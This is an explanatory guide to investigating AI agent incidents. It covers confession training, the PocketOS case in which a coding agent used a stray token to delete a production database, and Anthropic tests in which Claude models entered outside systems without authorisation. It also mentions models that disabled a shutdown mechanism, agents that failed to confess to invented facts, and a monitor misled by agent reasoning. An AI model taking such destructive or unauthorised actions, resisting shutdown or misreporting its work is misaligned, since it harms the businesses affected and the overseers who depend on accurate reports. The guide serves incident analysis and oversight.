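The studies above mostly tested models as they were. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI researchers tried to improve self-reports by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In a quarter of the training cases, the model had to report, after completing a task, whether it had complied with OpenAI's rules. A second model judged the report, and the reward depended only on its accuracy, so an honest report of a violation received the same reward as an honest report of compliance.

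The results were promising. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the trained model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. The most detailed figures come from five tests designed to provoke invented facts:

| Outcome | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Invented something and confessed | 39.2% |
| Invented something and didn't confess | 2.9% |
| Invented nothing but confessed anyway | 11.0% |
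| Invented nothing and didn't confess | 42.2% |

The model thus confessed in about 93% of the cases where it had invented something, but about 22% of its confessions were false (11.0 out of 50.2). That is accurate enough for a monitoring system, which only has to decide which answers a person should look at, but not for an incident report, where a false confession could lead the company to notify customers about a breach that never happened. Quartz reports that the model failed to confess about 4.4% of the time when it broke a rule. That figure is probably a share of all answers, because in at least one evaluation the model evidently failed to confess to a much larger share of its rule-breaking answers.

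A model also can't confess to an error that it has no sign of. According to ML Safety Newsletter, the missed cases the researchers observed came from confusion, not concealment. The agent that wrote to Ms Berg ended its run by stating that the reply had been sent, and nothing in its context showed that the address was someone else's. If it had been asked for a confession straight afterwards, it might well have reported no errors.

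Research on training models to report honestly has had mixed results. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporter as a removable set of extra weights that stay switched off during normal work, so the training can't affect the agent's ordinary behaviour. It also cites research in which training models to admit simple factual mistakes also led them to admit hidden goals. But *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models struggle to state the factors behind a decision even when they have correctly identified those factors as influential. The methods will very likely improve, but a company can't assume that the model it uses today has had such training.

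### The comparison with human witnesses

Investigators use people's accounts even though people are unreliable. After an aircraft accident, they interview the surviving crew even if the flight recorders are intact, and a hospital that reviews a medication error talks to the nurse. Human accounts have some of the same faults as a model's. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes, and viewers estimated higher speeds when the question used "smashed" instead of "hit". People also give tidy reasons for choices they made out of habit. It would be odd to reject a model's explanation for faults that investigators accept in witness statements.

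The comparison supports collecting self-explanations, but a pilot can add more evidence than a model can. A pilot saw the instruments, heard the alarm and may remember a confusing display that no recorder captured. The model's explanation comes from a transcript that the investigator can also read, plus whatever the model can recover from its own internal values, which at present isn't much. It therefore shouldn't count as a second source that corroborates the transcript. In the email run, the witness comparable to the pilot is e-205, who approved the draft and can describe what was on the screen and what it seemed to mean.

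One advantage a model has over a human witness is that an investigator can repeat a question without earlier answers affecting later ones, by putting it in different wordings to 50 fresh copies of the same conversation. If 48 answers give the surname search as the reason, the explanation is stable, though it could still be consistently wrong. If the reasons vary widely, none of them is sound enough to report as the cause.

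### What a self-explanation is good for

| Use | Example | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right place in a long log | "The customer lookup returned two records" | Open the entry, then compare it with the database's log |
| Drawing up a list of actions to undo | "I changed these four files" | Get the full list from the target system, since the agent's list is probably incomplete |
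| Warning of a dangerous state | "The backups are gone" | Inspect the system and restore a copy; until then, avoid steps that would make matters worse |
| Suggesting a cause | "The courier's message asked for the address" | Run the agent repeatedly with and without the supposed cause |
| Finding unclear instructions | "Two of my instructions conflict" | Read both instructions, reword them and test the agent again |
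| Drafting the account of events | A timeline in plain language | Have a person match every sentence to a log entry |

Looking for unclear instructions is probably the most underrated of these uses, because a real contradiction in the instructions is worth fixing even if it had nothing to do with the failure. Sarkar also allows for uses like this, where the model's explanation prompts a person to think and nobody mistakes it for a description of how the model works.

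How the employee asks affects how reliable the answer is. The team should first save the original records, then ask in a copy of the conversation with the tools disconnected, because an agent that still has its credentials may destroy evidence while trying to repair the damage. It may also help to present the transcript as another agent's work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from another source than when it appeared as their own reasoning, although those tests covered only single claims in mathematics and logic. Asking a second model to approve the explanation is a weak check, because the models that Dai and colleagues tested readily labelled an agent's own words as corroborated.

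The model's explanation should go into the case file under a label such as "model output, generated after the incident", with the exact question, the full input, the model version and the time. An entry might read: "Asked at 09:14 the next day, the model gave the surname search as the reason. The log shows that the search returned two customers. Nobody has tested whether this caused the disclosure."

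## Reconstructing an incident and writing the report

A model's explanation can go into the case file as a lead, but an incident report needs claims that a reader who distrusts the company can check. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.
2. Preserve the records, starting with those that expire first.
3. Build a timeline from independent sources.
4. Mark where the sources conflict and where they have gaps.
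5. List possible causes, including causes outside the model.
6. Test them.
7. Write the report, with a source for every claim.
8. Give each fix an owner and a date.

The steps overlap. The team may find a gap in the timeline and have to go back to a supplier for another export, and a legal deadline may force it to file a short first report before it has tested any possible cause.

### The deletion at PocketOS

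PocketOS makes booking software, mainly for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent was working on a routine task in staging, the test copy of the company's systems. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the founder, Crane, describes what followed. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an API token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

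Crane asked the agent for its reasons and published its answer as a confession. The company restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Crane's message of 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

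### Stopping the agent and saving the records

In a case like the one at PocketOS, the team has to disable the token at Railway and then check Railway's log for other requests made with it. Closing the agent's window would leave the token in its file, where the next agent could find it. Before disabling the token, someone should note its identifier, permissions and creation date, in case Railway no longer shows them afterwards.

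The agent shouldn't help with the repair. In Railway's account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab warns that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* similarly recommends that AI laboratories pause access to the model where possible while investigators find out whether the behaviour recurs.

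The team should collect the most fragile records first. The harness's session file and the agent's working directory can change within minutes, so the team should copy both before anyone reopens the project. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for replaying a run. The team should then collect exports from suppliers, followed by the history of prompts, permissions and software versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends that developers record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and how the agent got access.

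Screenshots are worth taking too. Railway's dashboard showed PocketOS's backups as unavailable when they still existed. Once Railway had fixed the display, a screenshot would have been the best evidence of what Crane could see that weekend.

Companies discover some incidents long after they happen. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January while gathering transcripts of its own security tests for an outside reviewer. If it had deleted its records after six months, nobody could have found the incident.

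### Three accounts of one deletion

Each row of a timeline needs a time, an event, a source and a note on how well other sources support it. The published accounts, together with Railway's release notes, Railway's *Changelog #0288*, yield this much:

| Time | Event | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent's request deletes the volume | Crane | Railway confirms that its API carried out the request |
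| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's managers publicly on X | Crane | The posts on X would confirm it |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway hasn't said whether it can recover the data | Crane | None |
| By Monday 27 April | Railway recovers the data | Railway | Crane confirms |
| About a week after the deletion at most | Railway delays API deletions by 48 hours | Railway's post and changelog | None from outside Railway |

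Railway's post repeats the deletion command and attributes it to Crane's post, so the match is not independent evidence of the command. Railway does independently confirm that its API received an authenticated request and carried it out. An internal report would replace "afternoon" with the exact time in Railway's API log.

The accounts differ most in what they explain:

| Question | Agent's confession | Crane | Railway |
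|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent delete the volume? | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | To fix a credential mismatch, on its own initiative | As a step towards fixing something unrelated |
| What made the deletion possible? | No answer | A token created for managing web domains, which turned out to work for everything | A token with access to the whole account |
| Why did it take effect at once? | No answer | The API asked for no confirmation | The API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay |
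| What happened to the backups? | No answer | Gone, except for one three months old | They looked unavailable, but the data was recoverable |
| Which rules did the agent break? | A ban on guessing and a rule about git commands | Every safety rule it had | No answer |

The text of the confession doesn't fully support Crane's reading. The only rule it quotes in full forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history. The agent deleted a disk volume through a web API, which the rule doesn't literally cover. The confession may therefore point to a gap in the instructions, and somebody should read the original file to check.

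Crane wrote that Railway couldn't restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Railway lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and anyone with an account could settle this by creating such a token. But none of the three kinds of token on Railway's list is limited by operation, so Crane may be right that an ordinary token for managing domains could also delete volumes. Railway also supports OAuth, with finer permissions, for outside applications.

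Crane concluded that the backups were gone from the dashboard and a line in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". That was reasonable on Saturday, but by Monday it had proved wrong. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Its post doesn't make clear which copy it restored from. Railway also says the recovery was complete, but Crane's message confirms only that the data was back. PocketOS could check by comparing the restored bookings with three months of payment records.

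No published account includes the full record of the run, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent had seen that the volume served production, whether one volume served both environments, or whether someone had switched off an approval step in Cursor. When Railway published its post, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. An honest report would list these questions as open, even though the confession gives an answer to the first.

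### Listing the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out). The last label describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume that a model has a human-like mind. Going through all three keeps a team from stopping at "the model made a mistake". For PocketOS, the list might begin like this:

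| Possible cause | Type | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions covered git commands but not deletions through an API | System | Read the instructions, then rerun the agent with a broader rule |
| The token could delete production volumes | Contextual | Look up its permissions |
| The API deleted volumes without delay | Contextual | Try it on an empty volume |
| The model treated the volume as part of staging | Cognitive | Rerun the agent with the volume clearly labelled "production" |

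The middle two can be checked without experimenting on the model, and they are enough to explain how a single request could remove the database. Only the first and last concern the agent's choice, and they take longer to check.

Investigators can rarely determine the cause of bad behaviour from the behaviour alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a fairly innocent explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite being instructed to allow shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the models stopped doing it when the instructions said that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

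### Why a rerun may turn out differently

An engineer who suspects the model will want to run it again on the same input. If the second run goes well, that proves little. A language model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread across the options. Reusing the same random seed repeats the software's random draws, and at a temperature near zero the software almost always picks the option with the highest score.

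Even then the output can change, because computers round numbers. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Model servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which they add numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on different text. The chance of a mismatch grows with the length of the run. If each of 40 steps had a 98% chance of matching the original, the whole run would match only about 45% of the time.

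Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the model version, temperature and random seeds, but these settings may be unavailable because many suppliers don't let customers fix a seed, and they retire old versions.

Replaying a run with recorded tool results removes the outside world as a source of variation. The replay harness restores the files, gives the model the saved context and intercepts every tool call. If a call matches the record, the harness returns the stored result and nothing leaves the test environment. An investigator could replay the PocketOS run this way, up to the deletion request, without any live token.

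A replay has no recorded result to return when the model makes a call that isn't in the record. The harness can then stop and log the call, send it to a disposable copy of the real system, or have another model invent a plausible result. Anthropic used invented results for its longer replays but warns that they may make the model's behavior unrepresentative. A restored state can also differ from the original in ways its fingerprint doesn't reveal, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with a missing random number generator.

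Replaying the recorded tool calls against a new gateway rule shows exactly whether the rule would have blocked the deletion, because the replay doesn't involve the model. That is often enough to choose a fix.

### Changing one factor at a time

Comparing runs with and without a supposed cause can test any explanation, not just the agent's own. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates these comparisons. The target model first answers each prompt 30 times. An investigating model then flags odd behaviour, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts, and a judge scores how well the results support the explanation.

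In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with the function `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

Such a large gap is hard to explain by chance, but smaller gaps take more runs to confirm. If an agent deletes a volume in 12 of 30 runs under one instruction and in 8 of 30 under another, the difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 24 points either way, so these runs don't show that the instruction matters. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. An agent that does something harmful once in 200 runs on average has an 86% chance of not doing it at all in 30.

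Investigators can get around this by starting each rerun shortly before the harmful action, when the agent is more likely to repeat it. The earlier steps then stay fixed, so a rerun can test what influenced the decision but not what led the agent to that point. For PocketOS, the team could start just after the agent found the token and compare runs with and without "production" in the volume's name. If deletions were much rarer with "production" in the name, that would support the claim in the confession about a wrong guess.

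A complete CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the target. Replaying a long agent run costs more, but still much less than a day of an engineer's time.

### Do interpretability tools help?

Interpretability tools read a model's internal values and are meant to show what those values represent. An investigator might hope to use them to find the cause without all these reruns. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool. One answers questions about the internal values, one translates them into prose, and one splits them into labelled features.

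A predicting model received a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the scores were:

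| Predicting model | Transcript alone | With question-answering tool | With prose tool | With feature tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools usually showed the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. The prose tool explicitly stated the cause for 0.6% of the claims where the edit actually mattered.

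In one example, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc". The name was the default value in the definition of a different tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The prose tool's output had suggested instead that Gemma was listing famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. Some suppliers' transcripts leave out tool definitions, and an investigator with only such a transcript could not have found this cause.

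The study examined fairly simple mistakes by two open models, so the tools may do better on elaborate misconduct. They may also point investigators to a possibility they would not have considered. In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence only. Most companies cannot access the internal values of the commercial models they use, and these results suggest that they are missing little.

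### Can a model find the step that went wrong?

A long run can have hundreds of steps, so a company would save time if a model could identify the one that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) set the task with the Who&When benchmark, in which a model reads the log of a failed run by several agents and identifies the agent and the step responsible. Its best-known figures are the original accuracies for identifying the step, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives as just 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts.

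Later results are better, though they depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, five methods run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026 | 184 | 30–36% |
| Who&When Pro, runs of one system with planted errors | 311 | 56–59% |
| AFTraj, natural failures only; GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55 | 55% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | 1,140 | 24% |

The last row is the closest to a company's long agent runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains failures from ordinary runs that averaged 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. Five existing methods found the exact step in 3 to 13% of cases, and the paper's own method found it in 24%. These results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might well do better.

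People also find it hard to identify the decisive step in a failure. When two annotators independently marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the paired choices were more than 20 steps apart. Part of the difficulty is that a failure may not have a single decisive step.

A guess that misses the exact step of the error can still be useful, especially in a long run. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method came within three steps of the error in about 60% of Who&When runs, but those runs average 22 steps, so a seven-step window covers about a third of the log. On LongRCA, the best method came within five steps in 37% of cases, and the eleven-step window covers only 7% of an average run. An investigator could sensibly read those steps first and then the rest.

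High scores can be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the runs with planted errors, on which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56 to 59%. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found every error, because planting an error left traces in the wording. Two models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, apparently because the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning text to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. A company offered a "root cause" product should therefore try it on its own past failures.

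At PocketOS, a perfect answer would probably have been the deletion request or the decision to look for a token. Neither would have revealed the token's permissions or the missing delay, because nobody set those during the run.

### What the report contains

A report that others can check needs at least the following:

- a summary of the event, the harm and the current state of the systems
- the systems, people and data affected, and how the team counted them
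- the versions and settings of the model, harness, instructions and tools
- the timeline, with a source for each entry
- the agent's credentials and permissions, and any approvals
- the safeguards that were active, and what each one did
- conflicts between sources, and facts the team couldn't establish
- the causes, with the test and result for each
- the fixes, with owners and dates
- a list of the preserved records and a history of changes to the report.

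Every factual sentence should lead to a record, identified precisely enough for someone else to find it: the log, the entry number, the time of export and the hash of the file. A label next to each claim helps readers who skip the appendix. For PocketOS, a few lines might read:

| Claim | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's API deleted the volume after one authenticated request | Railway's API log | Established |
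| The token had access to the whole account | Railway's record of the token | Established |
| Railway restored all the data | Railway's post; comparison with payment records still to do | Partly confirmed |
| The agent took the volume for a staging volume | The confession | Unconfirmed |

The first two labels apply only if PocketOS has obtained those records from Railway. If it had only the public posts, it would have to cite them instead.

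A first report can give the timeline, the harm and the steps already taken, and leave the section on causes open, because a team that waits until it knows the cause will publish too late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. They would need complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

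### How Anthropic corrected its first report

Anthropic's reports on its own models show what can go wrong in a quick first version of an incident report. In several security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July, a week after the company began its review and stopped all such tests. It gave the dates when Anthropic found the incidents and contacted the affected organisations. It also stated that the models had believed the systems were part of a simulation.

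In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The new assessment focuses on the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, and supports the correction with experiments. Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool result by itself, classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning in about 1% of cases.

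The team then restarted the run just before a harmful step and added evidence that the environment was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the step about 45% of the time either way. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole cause of the harm. An unmistakable notice that the system was live did stop the model from taking the step by its original route.

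The assessment is a good model for other incident reports. It describes each method together with its limits, notes that the team studied a fourth incident in less depth, and includes a full transcript of the most serious run for others to examine. It ends with dated corrections, one of which corrects the earlier statement that a research model had entered several systems; it had entered one. Anthropic had already described its safety changes in a separate post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the changes didn't have to wait for the analysis.

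This is still a company's report on its own product. Other language models graded much of the evidence, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause in the training. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### Using an AI-drafted report

A language model can turn hundreds of log entries into a readable timeline in minutes, and there is no good reason to have a person do this from scratch. But the draft can read well and still be wrong. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, still describes deleted backups and significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. It also gives a "30-hour outage", apparently from the 30 hours Crane had waited for an answer about recovery, and lists the industry as real estate, though PocketOS's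 customers mainly rent out cars.

A safer process makes the draft easy to check:

1. Give the model the preserved records, with a number for every entry, and require an entry number after each sentence.
2. Have a program confirm that the entries exist and that times, amounts and names match them.
3. Have the program list every payment, deletion, message and approval that the draft doesn't cite, since a smooth summary hides omissions.
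4. Have a person read each remaining sentence against its entry, and decide on causes, responsibility and severity.

The drafting model should also review the record once without the agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, an AI monitor that read the reasoning flagged about 1% of the actions in the most serious run, because the agent's references to a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was happening. When the monitor was given only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about half. A model that drafts a report could be misled in the same way. The section on causes can include the agent's reasoning, labelled as the agent's.

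### From facts to fixes

Most of Railway's fixes follow directly from facts about its own systems:

| Fact | Fix | Status in Railway's posts |
|---|---|---|
| The API deleted volumes at once, while the dashboard waited 48 hours | API deletions can now be undone for 48 hours | Done |
| Deleting a volume made its backups look unavailable | Railway also delays the deletion of backups | Done |
| Customers could easily create a token with more access than they needed | A clearer choice of permissions | Under review |

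As with Replit's fixes, none of these depended on the agent's confession.

Each fix needs a test as well as an owner. PocketOS could create an empty volume, delete it through the API and try to restore it, which takes minutes. The test would also show what the fix doesn't prevent. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself, but the fix adds a 48-hour delay instead. An agent with a broad enough token can presumably still take a production database offline, and the company's customers will notice the outage before anyone restores the database.

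Regardless of how the blame is shared, PocketOS could assign fixes of its own: keep a recent backup with another company, remove tokens from files that agents can read, and replace the git rule with a gateway check that covers every kind of deletion. Anthropic similarly planned its fixes in July as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the tests.
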